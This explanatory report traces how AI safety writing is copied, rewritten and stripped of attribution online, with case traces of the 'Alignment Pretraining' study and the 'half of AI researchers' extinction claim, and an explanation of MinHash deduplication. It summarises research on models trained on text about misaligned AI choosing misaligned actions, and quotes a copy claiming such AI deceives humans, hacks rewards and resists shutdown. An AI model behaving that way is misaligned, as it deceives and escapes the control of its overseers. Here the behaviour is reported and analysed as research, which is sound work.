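# AI safety writing copied without its sources: how to trace the copies, count them and test what language models learn from them

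## How AI safety writing is copied and how the copies reach a model

AI safety writing discusses how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. It includes technical papers, surveys of experts, forum posts and long essays, most of which are free to read online. Other websites reprint, summarise and rewrite this work, sometimes omitting the author's name or changing the numbers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text that developers gather across the web. Many can also search the web while answering. Either way, a model can receive a copy instead of the original.

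The provenance of a text is the record of its author, date, version, place of first publication and any later changes. The original is the first publication of a text or finding by the people who produced it. A reprint keeps most of the original's wording, perhaps with small cuts. A rewrite puts the same content in new words, and is now usually written by a language model. An aggregator site mainly reprints, summarises or rewrites other people's work. A copy cluster is the set of texts that derive from one original. Ten texts in a cluster count as one piece of evidence, whereas an independent report, whose author gathered the information separately, adds another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) draw the same distinction for news in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They use "chain" for a group of articles that their software links by similar wording, and they caution that a chain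 may not match how the articles were actually copied from one another.

### One paper and its copies

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a language model on text about misaligned AI (systems that act against their developers' intentions) makes the model more likely to act that way. They trained several fairly small models on web text, varying only the material about AI, and asked each one to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in written scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI and 9% with extra documents about well-behaved AI.

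The same team, signing as Cam, Puria and colleagues (2025), first posted the finding under the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, on 21 December 2025. They posted the paper, a later version, on the preprint server arXiv on 15 January 2026 and revised it on 19 February. The forum post has a byline, a date and a link to the project's website, but three of the six authors appear only as "Cam", "Puria" and "andyk", so a simple search by surname would miss them. The post was also a draft. The drop given as 45% to 9% in the revised paper was 41% to 4% in the post, so a copy with the lower numbers may be a faithful copy of the December text.

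Mirrors tend to preserve most of this. A podcast edition of the post appeared two days later. Its listing credits the post to Cam, Radmard and colleagues (2025), and the edition kept all six names, the opening summary and the authors' note that they were still collecting feedback. The UK AI Security Institute, where one of the authors works, has a page with the abstract of the paper by Tice and colleagues and their full names.

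Even a nearly complete reprint can change or lose details. One site that expands links from Hacker News, a technology discussion board, reproduces the whole arXiv page for Tice and colleagues' paper, including the authors, both dates and the permanent identifier, but its headline replaces the original "causes" with "creates". In plain text, the abstract's link to the project website becomes the words "this http URL", because the address was only in the hyperlink.

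The rewrite on clawdbytes (2026), a site of short AI news items, loses far more. It names no authors and credits the work to "researchers from an undisclosed institution", although the paper lists four institutions on its first page. It keeps the paper's arXiv number and the drop from 45% to 9%, so a careful reader could still find the source. Every experimental figure in the rewrite also appears in the paper's abstract, which suggests that the person or program that wrote it had read only the abstract. The abstract describes the effects as "dampened" by post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The rewrite replaces that word with a warning that developers cannot simply fix the problem downstream. This warning is hard to reconcile with the full paper, where the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI had a lower misalignment rate after post-training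 than the model trained on ordinary text. The rewrite also has "creates" in its title. Its writer may have taken the title from the Hacker News submission, but the rewrite has no date of its own, so the copying could have gone the other way.

Automated summaries can also put a real name on the wrong text. *AI text now comprises 35% of new web content* (2026), on the site Astrobobo Content Engine, is a machine-made digest of a research paper. The ready-made citation below it credits the digest to Jonas Dolezal and three co-authors, who wrote the paper. The words "rewrite of" appear later in the citation, but anyone who shortens it to names and a title will credit four researchers with sentences they never wrote. The paper is about AI text on the web, not AI safety, but the same template would misattribute a digest of any paper. For someone tracing who holds which position in an alignment debate,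 a false attribution like this is probably worse than a missing name.

None of these copies clearly comes from a site funded by advertising. The evidence on such sites comes from other subjects, where the usual change is an invented byline. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) found 18 machine-written sites on recipes, homes and lifestyle that all collect advertising money through one account. The sites have more than 290,000 posts in total, and each site credits all its articles to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait.

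### The training route

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Developers commonly start from a crawl, a bulk download of public web pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs one roughly once a month. The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* describes two of the files that Common Crawl provides, one with the full code of each page and one with just the body text. Websites often store the author and date in fields of the code that readers never see, so a developer who starts from the body-text file loses those fields. However, only about 10% to 15% of the English-language pages that Pew sampled had a publication date field in the first place.

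Developers who start from the full code have to extract the main text themselves. The study by He and Govindan illustrates this step and the next two. To detect machine-written sites, they cleaned 50.3 million archived pages with tools that makers of training corpora also use. Their extraction program returns roughly what a browser displays in reading mode, without menus, sidebars or recommendations, so it can remove an author box in a sidebar or a footer with a link to the original.

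A quality filter, which is a rule or trained classifier, then decides which pages stay. He and Govindan used one designed for training data, which first deletes every line that does not end in punctuation, including most bylines, datelines and headlines. They did not measure how many names this removes, but the rule would delete a line with only an author's name and a date, even on a page that passes the filter. An attribution inside a full sentence ("Tice and colleagues report that...") would remain. Only 27.1% of the pages were left after this step, and most of the others were removed because they had too little English text or none.

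Deduplication finds repeated or nearly repeated documents and removes or marks them. He and Govindan looked for repetition only within each site, which brought the share down to 20.7%. People who build training corpora usually compare pages across sites as well. If they keep a reprint without a byline and delete the original, the whole cluster of copies loses the author's name. Deduplication misses most rewrites because they share too little wording with the original for ordinary methods to match.

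Finally, developers combine the remaining text into a training mixture and decide how much each source counts, called its source weight. The crawler recorded the address of every page, and many datasets keep it as a separate field, but the model trains only on the text unless developers add the address to it. Without the address, the model has no direct way to distinguish a paper from a rewrite of it on an unknown site.

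AI safety writing gets through these steps. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* states that AI agents are exposed to AI safety discourse through the internet text they learn from. Tice and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the amount. When they removed material about AI from an existing web corpus, their list of blocked terms flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The list covered AI discussion in general and hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so safety research must be a much smaller share. The proportion of copies within that share is unknown.

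### The retrieval route

In retrieval, a search system picks pages when someone asks a question, software extracts their text, and the model writes an answer from that text, often with links. The page's address is usually kept because the citation requires it, but if the search system picked a rewrite, the citation leads to the rewrite. The author and date reach the model only if the copy still includes them and the software extracts them.

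Machine-written sites are common in the results that such systems draw on. In 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing, and for 43.8% of them at least one top-ten result came from a site whose prose is mostly machine-written. Bing ranked those sites barely lower than others (a median position of 12 against 11). In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, and a detection program classed about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated. Neither team asked questions about AI safety.

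The routes also differ in how long a copy lasts. After a site owner deletes a page, search systems should eventually stop returning it, but it stays in any corpus that already includes it.

### How much copying there is

No published study appears to count how often websites copy AI safety writing, or how many of the copies omit the author's name. Direct evidence is limited to individual cases like the ones above and signs that safety writing is present in training corpora. The figures below therefore come from research and reporting on advertising, the web as a whole, and news.

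Many copied pages exist to earn advertising money. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), an Axios report from October, gives data from the ad measurement firm DoubleVerify on low-quality machine-written pages. Monthly ad requests from these pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. A page makes an ad request when it loads and has a slot to fill, so the figure tracks visits and ad slots more closely than the number of pages. DoubleVerify sells tools for detecting such sites, so it has some interest in the problem looking large.

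Running a large network of AI-written sites costs little. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* reports on a network of more than 200 sites, run by a single operator, that DoubleVerify described in March 2026. The operator spent less than $2.25 on each article page and left the instructions to the language model visible in the sites' code. Many of the domains had hosted legitimate work before their previous owners let the registrations lapse, so a domain's age is weak evidence that its current contents are trustworthy.

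Some operators acquire a reputation by buying established publications. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the magazine Futurism, described how Brown Brothers Media bought established online publications and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. The company claimed 50 million page views a month in 2025. The reporters found plagiarism and fake authors with fraudulent credentials, and when they started asking questions, the company began deleting large amounts of content. On 30 September, they reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) that it had stopped publishing, at least for the time being. Its publications, which included *Space Daily* and *Silicon Canals*, often ran many slight variations of one story. A program that counts publications could easily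 count those as separate reports.

For the web as a whole, the broadest estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, who sampled 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of their detection programs. The main measurements count different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with AI-generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 | about 24% |
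| Pew Research Center | English pages with signs of AI authorship, among those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites whose prose is mostly machine-written, January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

These estimates are not fully consistent. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on only around one in ten .com pages in its 2026 samples, well below what Visokay and colleagues' overall figure would suggest. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and adjusted for machine-written text that detectors miss. He and Govindan treat their figure as a lower bound because their detector failed on sites they generated with several of the newest models.

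Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites contain AI-generated text, against 11.6% on the most central ones, and that the two least connected groups of sites account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since late 2021. A search for copies limited to well-known sites would miss most of that growth. But these estimates don't measure copying, because a page can be entirely machine-written without repeating anyone's article, and a person can copy a paper by hand.

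The closest available measurement of copying is for news. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. That figure is not a sound estimate for AI safety writing. When they classified 150 of the linked pairs, 114 were agency stories, articles that one owner shared among its own titles, or licensed material. Eight came from press releases, 27 were software errors, and one was an aggregator republishing another outlet's article. News copying in those years was mostly an arrangement between publishers, and it left the wording largely intact. AI safety papers have no equivalent of a news agency, and the most damaging copy of *Alignment Pretraining* described above is a rewrite. The software behind the 18.9% figure could not detect rewrites when the researchers tested it.

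## Tracing a text to its original and recording what changed

Software that links articles by similar wording misses most rewrites, so much of the work of tracing them is manual. The procedure below works for a whole text, such as a paper, and for a single claim repeated without the surrounding text, such as a survey result.

### The procedure

1. Find the original and list its later versions with their dates. Save a copy of each. On arXiv, old versions stay available, and adding "v1" to a paper's number opens the first one. Authors can edit forum posts and wiki pages without leaving a visible record, so for those it helps to look for captures in a web archive.
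2. Collect the copies. Search for the title and the paper's identifier, then for odd phrases and combinations of figures, because a rewrite may lose the title and keep the numbers.
3. Put everything in order of date.
4. Log seven things for each copy: the author, the institution, the title, the link to the original, the numbers, the hedges and the conclusion.
5. Compare each entry with every version of the original. Mark it as kept, missing, added, changed or taken from an earlier version. If one version remains unchecked, leave the entry open.
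6. Work out which copies came from other copies.

The same post can have different dates on different sites. The Alignment Forum dates the post by Tice and colleagues 21 December 2025, while LessWrong, a larger forum that shares posts with it, has 20 December. The two sites probably use different time zones, and a one-day gap shouldn't count as an alteration. If a page has no date, the first capture in a web archive gives the latest day it could have appeared, and the newest event or version mentioned on the page gives the earliest.

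Some information looks missing only because of a page's template. On the UK AI Security Institute's page for the paper by Tice and colleagues, "No items found" appears under the heading "Authors", with the six names below it. A program that collects only the "Authors" field could log the paper as anonymous.

A hedge is any word or clause that limits a claim, such as "may", "among those who answered" or "in models of this size". A log entry about a hedge works best when it quotes the original and copied sentences side by side, because a note such as "less cautious" is hard for anyone else to check.

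The sixth step relies mostly on shared mistakes. If two copies contain the same mistake, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third text. A shared correct figure is little evidence of how the copies are related, because each could have taken it from the original. Scholars use the same rule to reconstruct the family trees of old manuscripts. The rule fails for mistakes that two writers could easily make independently, such as rounding 9% up to 10%.

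Originals also contain inconsistencies. In the paper by Tice and colleagues, a sentence in an appendix gives the size of one part of the post-training data as 150 thousand pairs of answers, but the table below it adds up to 259,922, so a copy with either number matches part of the paper.

### First trace: *Alignment Pretraining*

The paper by Tice and colleagues has at least four versions or records to check: the forum post, the January and February versions on arXiv, and the record at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Most of the known copies date from around 19 May 2026, but Intelligibberish's *AI Learns to Be Dangerous From Stories About Dangerous AI* dates from 13 April.

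The next table compares the misalignment rates. The rates in the post and the revision are for models before post-training. The last column is from a page on lavx.hu. A dash means the log has no entry for that cell.

| Training data | Forum post, December 2025 | Revised paper, February 2026 | Intelligibberish, April 2026 | lavx.hu, about 19 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 41% | 45% | 45% | 27% |
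| Web text with most AI material removed | – | 31% | – | – |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 61% | 51% | 51% | 45% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 4% | 9% | 9% | – |

Someone who had only the December post would mark all three of Intelligibberish's figures as altered, although they match the revision exactly.

The headline figures in the post by Tice and colleagues and in its revision also describe different models, which the row labels don't show. In the post, the model that scored 4% had learned from web text with most AI material removed, and the team added the extra documents only in midtraining, a short late stage of pretraining. The 9% in the revision is for a model that learned from unfiltered text and received the extra documents throughout. The closest equivalent of the post's 4% model is in an appendix of the revision, with a rate of about 2%. The 61% in the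 post is for a model that received the documents about misaligned AI only in midtraining, and the corresponding figure in the revision is 67%. Anyone who compared only the labels might wrongly report that the team had scaled back its claims between drafts.

The lavx.hu figures are harder to trace. The page's 27% baseline matches neither the post nor the revision, and its figure for the model with extra misaligned documents is 45%, which is the revision's baseline. In the revision's post-training results, the model that received misaligned documents throughout scored 27%, and the one that received them only in midtraining scored 45%. The writer or program behind the page may have combined figures from different parts of the paper. The January version could also have had other numbers, so the log entry should stay open until someone has compared that version with the page.

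The table compares the remaining fields. Its last two columns cover clawdbytes, the site described earlier, and PulseAugur's *AI alignment discourse may create self-fulfilling misalignment, study finds*, a machine-written summary with a list of links.

| Field | Revised paper | Intelligibberish | ClawdBytes | PulseAugur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Six names | None | None | None |
| Institution | Four | The same four | "undisclosed" | None |
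| Title | "Causes" | Not given | "Creates" | "creates", in the links |
| Identifier | arXiv number | None in the text | arXiv number | arXiv number, in the links |
| Rates | 45%, 31%, 51%, 9% | 45%, 51%, 9% | 45%, 9% | None |
| Hedges | Small models, two-option scenarios, one training run each | Small models | Small models | "may", "might" |
| Conclusion | Choosing pretraining data can complement post-training | Post-training can't fix the problem | Later fixes are not enough | Public discussion may cause misalignment |

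#### Conclusions and hedges

Intelligibberish opens with the claim that training on text about misaligned AI produces a system that "deceives humans, hacks reward signals, and resists shutdown". The models in the study only picked one of two written options and did none of those things. The study lists this as a limitation, because models of that size can't carry out realistic tasks. ClawdBytes calls the effect "reproducible", but the researchers could not afford to repeat their training runs with different random starting points.

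Intelligibberish states that models pretrained on negative material about AI were still more misaligned after post-training. That was true in the December post, where the model with extra misaligned documents scored 60% and the ordinary one 46%. In the revision, the main model with misaligned documents scored 27%, lower than the ordinary model's 35%, but two side models that received the misaligned documents late in training scored about 45%. The claim is therefore correct for the post and the two side models, but wrong for the main model, which is the one behind the 51% that Intelligibberish reports a few paragraphs earlier. "Partly out of date" would be a fairer entry for the claim than "invented".

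Two smaller entries should also stay open. Intelligibberish quotes the researchers as saying "dampened, but did not eliminate", but the wording in the abstract is "dampened, but persist through post-training". The meaning is close, and the quoted words may be in another version. Intelligibberish also gives the number of post-training examples as 4.5 million, but the tables in the revision add up to about 2.4 million. A caption in the December post gives the figure as over four million, so the team may have counted in two ways.

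#### A faithful copy of a withdrawn result

In a December post, Tice and colleagues reported that some further training on harmless material, such as coding questions, undid much of the benefit of post-training. They then repeated the test with far more data and a slightly different mix, and the effect did not appear. They have since added a footnote explaining this and saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", but the abstract and results section still contain the original claim.

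The post had one footnote when the podcast edition came out two days after it. It now has two, so the narration almost certainly predates the correction. Someone who copied the post's abstract word for word today would also repeat a result that its authors no longer believe. A log that records only changes of wording would list both copies as accurate, so it needs a separate mark for withdrawn claims.

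#### The title and the three sources

The forum post, the current arXiv listing, the ICML record for Tice and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute's page all have "Causes" in the title. The arXiv listing shows the newest version's title, so only the page for the January version remains to be checked. If it also has "Causes", then "Creates" is an alteration.

PulseAugur labels its summary as written by Google's Gemini model "from 3 sources". The first is the Hacker News submission of the paper. The other two are posts on Mastodon (a network of linked social media sites) with the same headline and arXiv number, and one of them has a Hacker News tag. Nobody in this chain interviewed an author, repeated an experiment or, as far as the posts show, read the paper, so the three sources count as one when weighing evidence.

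PulseAugur's summary also changes the subject. Tice and colleagues studied text about how AI systems behave, most of which language models wrote for the experiment. The summary attributes the danger to how the public discusses alignment. Adding "may" makes the sentence sound more careful but doesn't correct this change.

The shared word "creates" suggests that the Hacker News headline, both Mastodon posts, PulseAugur's list and the ClawdBytes rewrite form one branch of the family tree. Intelligibberish appears to belong to another branch. It came out about five weeks before the May copies. It also includes the 51% figure and a loss of 2 to 4 percentage points on general ability tests. Neither is in the abstract, so its writer or program must have used the full paper or a detailed account of it.

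### Second trace: "half of AI researchers"

In 2023, many articles and talks repeated some version of the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Most neither linked to nor described the survey behind it, so anyone tracing the claim has to start from its numbers.

The original is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey from June to August 2022. They started with everyone who had published at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021. They randomly divided these researchers between their own survey and another team's, and wrote to about 4,271 people whose email addresses they could find. They received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

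Three questions in the survey concerned extinction or something close to it:

| Question | Outcome | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five outcomes with probabilities that add up to 100% | Not given in the summary | 5% |
| AI advances | Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 149 | 5% |
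| Loss of control | Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% |

The differences between the questions matter for the trace. In the questionnaire that AI Impacts exported on 3 August 2022, respondents to the long-run impact question had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That question mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a respondent could have had a permanent dictatorship in mind. The other two questions make no assumption about high-level machine intelligence, but they combine extinction with disempowerment.

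The medians are also slightly odd. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher than the broader question's. AI Impacts points out that different random groups answered the two questions, so the answers don't have to be consistent, and that people may have found the more specific story more believable.

#### How the wording changed

"Half" and "10%" can come from either of two questions in the survey. On the long-run impact question, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the loss-of-control question, the median was 10%, so at least half of the 162 people gave that figure or higher. The same survey also supports much less alarming claims, since the median answer on long-run impact was 5% and a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

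Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, repeated the claim in their March 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*. They said that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct "from our inability to control AI". The quoted phrase suggests that the claim came from the loss-of-control question. Harris and Raskin left out disempowerment and generalized from the 162 people who had answered to "AI researchers".

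Later that month, Harris and Raskin wrote an essay in the *New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which AI Impacts lists among notable citations of the survey. The essay restored the words about disempowerment but left out the loss of control, and it attributed the risk to future AI systems in general. That wording is close to the question about AI advances, which had a median answer of 5%. The essay also mentioned more than 700 people, the number who responded to the whole survey, and described them as researchers behind the leading AI companies. The survey went to people who had published at two conferences, many of whom work at universities.

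In April, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of "causing human extinction". By this point, the claim no longer mentioned the number of respondents, the response rate, disempowerment or loss of control. It is unclear whether Tegmark took it from Harris and Raskin, the survey or elsewhere, because his wording has no distinctive error that would identify the source.

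A sentence closer to the original would be longer and much less quotable: "In a 2022 survey with a 17% response rate, 48% of the machine learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction."

#### The critics and the 4 percent figure

In an April 2023 blog post, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI, checked the claim and was not convinced by the survey. Critics mainly objected that few people had answered the extinction questions, that most of those invited had not responded at all, and that those who did respond may have been unusually worried. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher who took part, also thought the wording of the questions made it obvious that the organisers did not want an unbiased answer.

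Some critics put the response rate for the extinction question at 4%. The figure appears to come from dividing the 162 answers on loss of control by the 4,271 people invited, which gives 3.8%. The same calculation for the AI advances question gives 3.5%.

The division is correct, but the result is not a response rate, which should count only people who had the chance to answer. The survey software showed each extinction question to a random subset of respondents, so most of the other 576 never saw the loss-of-control question. The 2022 summary does not give the number of people who saw each question. In the 2023 survey, people answered a typical question 96% of the time when they saw it, and the most-skipped question at least 90% of the time. If 2022 was similar, the real rate for the extinction questions was around 16%.

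A search for the 4 percent figure may also lead to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where it is the response rate of a separate survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) that AI Impacts cites for comparison.

Random assignment makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, the share of people who gave 10% or more has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The 83% of invited researchers who did not respond create much more uncertainty. Suppose that all 738 respondents had answered the long-run impact question, with 48% giving at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 8%, if every non-respondent would have given less than 10%, to 91%, if they all would have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence beyond the survey answers about who chose not to respond.

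#### AI Impacts' reply

At first, there was little evidence of this kind. On 4 August 2022, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote up the results with Grace, replied to a question about self-selection in a discussion under *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). He said he did not think they had data on selection bias and could not think of a good way to measure it.

The later FAQ has a much fuller answer, although most of its evidence is from the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. So few people can have left because the extinction questions put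 them off.

In 2022, Grace tested invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about extinction from AI. Each combination had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She notes that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

Researchers with a strong prior interest in AI risk can't be the reason for the 5% median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. The most useful check is a question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had the same 5% median as all respondents.

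AI Impacts also found differences in response rates that could bias the results in either direction. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often than average, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

This evidence makes it unlikely that the 5% median came from alarmed researchers answering the survey in disproportionate numbers. It gives weaker support to the popular sentence, which depends on the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%. The FAQ reports no similar check for that share. A fairly small bias among respondents could move it from 48% to 40% or 55%, so "half of AI researchers" implies more precision than the survey supports.

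The survey team also agrees with part of the criticism. According to the FAQ, it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. AI Impacts accepts that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction", as the sentence in *Time* did, can mislead. The numbers also depend on how researchers ask the question. AI Impacts cites a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues that found a median of 2% on a similar question. The FAQ mentions a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which one group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when it saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this effect would hold widely, since it knows of only one case.

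The FAQ has an error of its own that other texts could copy. A footnote listing the medians from three surveys labels two of the surveys 2022. The one with four medians must be from 2023, because that survey added a question about extinction within 100 years.

### How often summaries distort research

Two traces are too few to show how common such changes are. The best-known measurement for language models is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). It compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals, such as "the treatment works" in place of "the treatment worked in this trial".

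Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Compared directly with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. Newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages may not apply to rewrites made in 2026.

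The first trace fits this pattern well, since Intelligibberish turned a result about small models and two-option scenarios into a general statement about what AI systems become. But Peters and Chin-Yee measured only the scope of conclusions, so their rates exclude missing authors, wrong institutions and figures assigned to the wrong model. No published study appears to measure those errors in copies of AI safety papers.

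The closest evidence on attribution is about news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists evaluate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. These rates could be higher than for a program that rewrites a single paper, because an assistant answering a question about the news has to find its sources as well as summarise them.

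People distorted research long before language models did. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. Of the releases, 33% made stronger causal claims than the paper. When a release exaggerated this way, 81% of the related news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it is a good reason to look for a press release, abstract or thread between a paper and its copies before deciding who changed a claim.

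## Grouping copies: what deduplication finds and misses

A person can compare one paper with a dozen copies by hand, but in a corpus of millions of pages, software has to propose the copy clusters first, usually with methods from deduplication. No published study appears to measure how well these methods work on AI safety writing, so the error rates below are from news, books and general web text.

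### Exact copies and shared wording

Exact hashing is the deduplication method that needs the least computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. Software computes a code for every document and looks for repeats. Changing a single character changes the code, so a reprint that has lost its byline doesn't match the original.

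For this reason, developers often use exact hashing only as a first pass. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts with exact hashing, then uses a method called MinHash to find pairs of texts that may be near-copies. It then usually compares each pair token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

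Near-copy detection needs a measure of shared wording. Software cuts each document into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of words or characters, and treats the document as the set of its shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a paper has the sentence "the model chose the misaligned action in 45% of cases" and a copy replaces "chose" with "picked". Each sentence has eight three-word shingles. Five of the 11 distinct shingles appear in both sentences, so the similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. With single words it would be 0.80, and with five-word shingles 0.33.

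Changing one word in a long article barely lowers its similarity to the original, because the change affects only a few of several hundred shingles. Shingle comparison misses rewrites because their changes are spread through the text. If someone replaces every fifth word, 80% of the words are still in place, but every five-word shingle contains a changed word, so the similarity falls to about zero.

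A similarity threshold therefore means little unless the shingle is known. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, used 13-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8 to check for overlap between datasets. According to the paper, these settings catch nearly verbatim copies and are meant to ignore paraphrases and summaries.

The choice of shingle can affect the clusters more than the amount of duplication found. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a project on Armenian language models, compared two programs on the same 5.82 million documents. The program with five-word shingles marked 22.4% of them for removal, and the one with 30-character shingles marked 23.5%. On a sample of 100,000 documents, the programs agreed on 99.2% of the individual documents, but the second program reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's clusters exactly. Anyone who publishes a list of copy clusters should also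 give the shingle and threshold.

Jaccard similarity can also miss copying when one text is much shorter than the other. A site might reprint only a paper's abstract, which has 200 shingles when the full paper has 10,000. Even if every word is unchanged, the similarity is 0.02. A containment score divides the overlap by the number of shingles in the shorter text, so here it would be 1.

Partial copies can survive ordinary deduplication. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, reports a containment test that the team ran after removing near-duplicates. Of 2,944 sampled documents, 180 (about 6%) still had at least half their content in the training part of the corpus. For AI safety papers, a containment test against the abstract is probably worth the extra work, since several copies of *Alignment Pretraining* appear to come from the abstract alone.

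### How MinHash and banding work

A corpus of one million documents has about 500 billion pairs to compare. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) needed five days to compare all pairs among three million web pages, even using compressed versions of the pages. A standard pipeline with MinHash and banding took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

MinHash replaces each document's shingles with a short list of numbers, called the document's signature. To compute each number, the software applies a hash function to every shingle in the document and keeps the smallest result. It uses a different hash function for each number, often around a hundred in total.

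Signatures are useful because the chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals their Jaccard similarity. A hash function in effect puts all the shingles from both documents in a random order. Each shingle is equally likely to come first, and the documents have the same smallest result only if they share the shingle that does. The fraction of matching positions in two signatures therefore estimates the similarity. With 112 hash functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

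Banding avoids having to compare every pair of signatures. The software cuts each signature into bands of several numbers and compares two documents only if they match on every number in at least one band. If S is the similarity, b the number of hash functions in each band and r the number of bands, the chance that the software compares the pair is:

P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

The corpus of mathematical web pages that Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nemotron-CC-Math* used b = 13 and r = 20. For a pair with a similarity of 0.81:

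- The chance that one band matches is 0.81^13, or about 0.065.
- The chance that all 20 bands fail to match is (1 − 0.065)^20, or about 0.26.
- The chance that at least one matches is therefore about 0.74.

For a pair with a similarity of 0.04, the chance is around 1 in 10^17. More computers would not help, because the two texts share almost no shingles.

Papers assign the letters differently. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) uses the same formula with B for the number of bands and R for the number of hash functions in each. The difference is easy to miss when copying settings from one program to another. Changing 20 bands of 13 hash functions to 13 bands of 20 lowers the chance at a similarity of 0.81 from 0.74 to 0.18.

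Other corpora were deduplicated with settings that catch more copies. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) combines several multilingual web datasets, and *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) studies duplicates in English web text. The table applies the formula to their settings and to those of *Wieszcz-XIX*.

| Corpus | Hash functions per band | Bands | P at 0.60 | P at 0.81 | P at 0.90 |
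|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 13 | 20 | 0.03 | 0.74 | over 0.99 |
| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 8 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Fang and colleagues | 9 | 14 | 0.13 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
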